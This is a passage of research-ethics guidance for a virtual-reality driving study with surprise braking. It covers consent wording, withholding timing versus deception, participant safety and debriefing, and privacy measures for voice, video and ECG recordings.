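Participants need to know that the experiment may frighten them, but not when or how. The consent form could state that the ride may include sudden events, such as hard braking, that some people find upsetting. This warning will make everyone a little more watchful and probably weaken the surprise, but comparisons between groups remain fair as long as all groups read the same text.

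Withholding the timing of the braking is easier to justify than giving participants false information, as the Leuven team did about the pedestrian. People with heart problems, epilepsy or neck injuries should not take part. Participants should be able to end the ride immediately, and it helps to practise this beforehand, because they cannot see a real button while wearing a headset.

Afterwards, the researchers should explain the purpose of the stop and ask again whether they may keep the data. They can call participants the next day to check for neck pain or lingering anxiety. On the call, they should ask an open question, because listing symptoms may lead people to expect them.

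### Privacy of bodily data

Removing names does not make the recordings anonymous, because a person's voice, video of them, and possibly the way they move can still identify them. An ECG can reveal an irregular heartbeat that the participant did not know about, so the consent form should say whether the researchers will look for such problems and report them.

The team can reduce the privacy risk by turning speech into transcripts and video into joint positions, then deleting the originals by a stated date. Other researchers can check most of the analysis with the skin conductance curves, heartbeat times and braking data. If a carmaker pays for the study, the consent form should say whether the company will receive individual recordings or only group averages.
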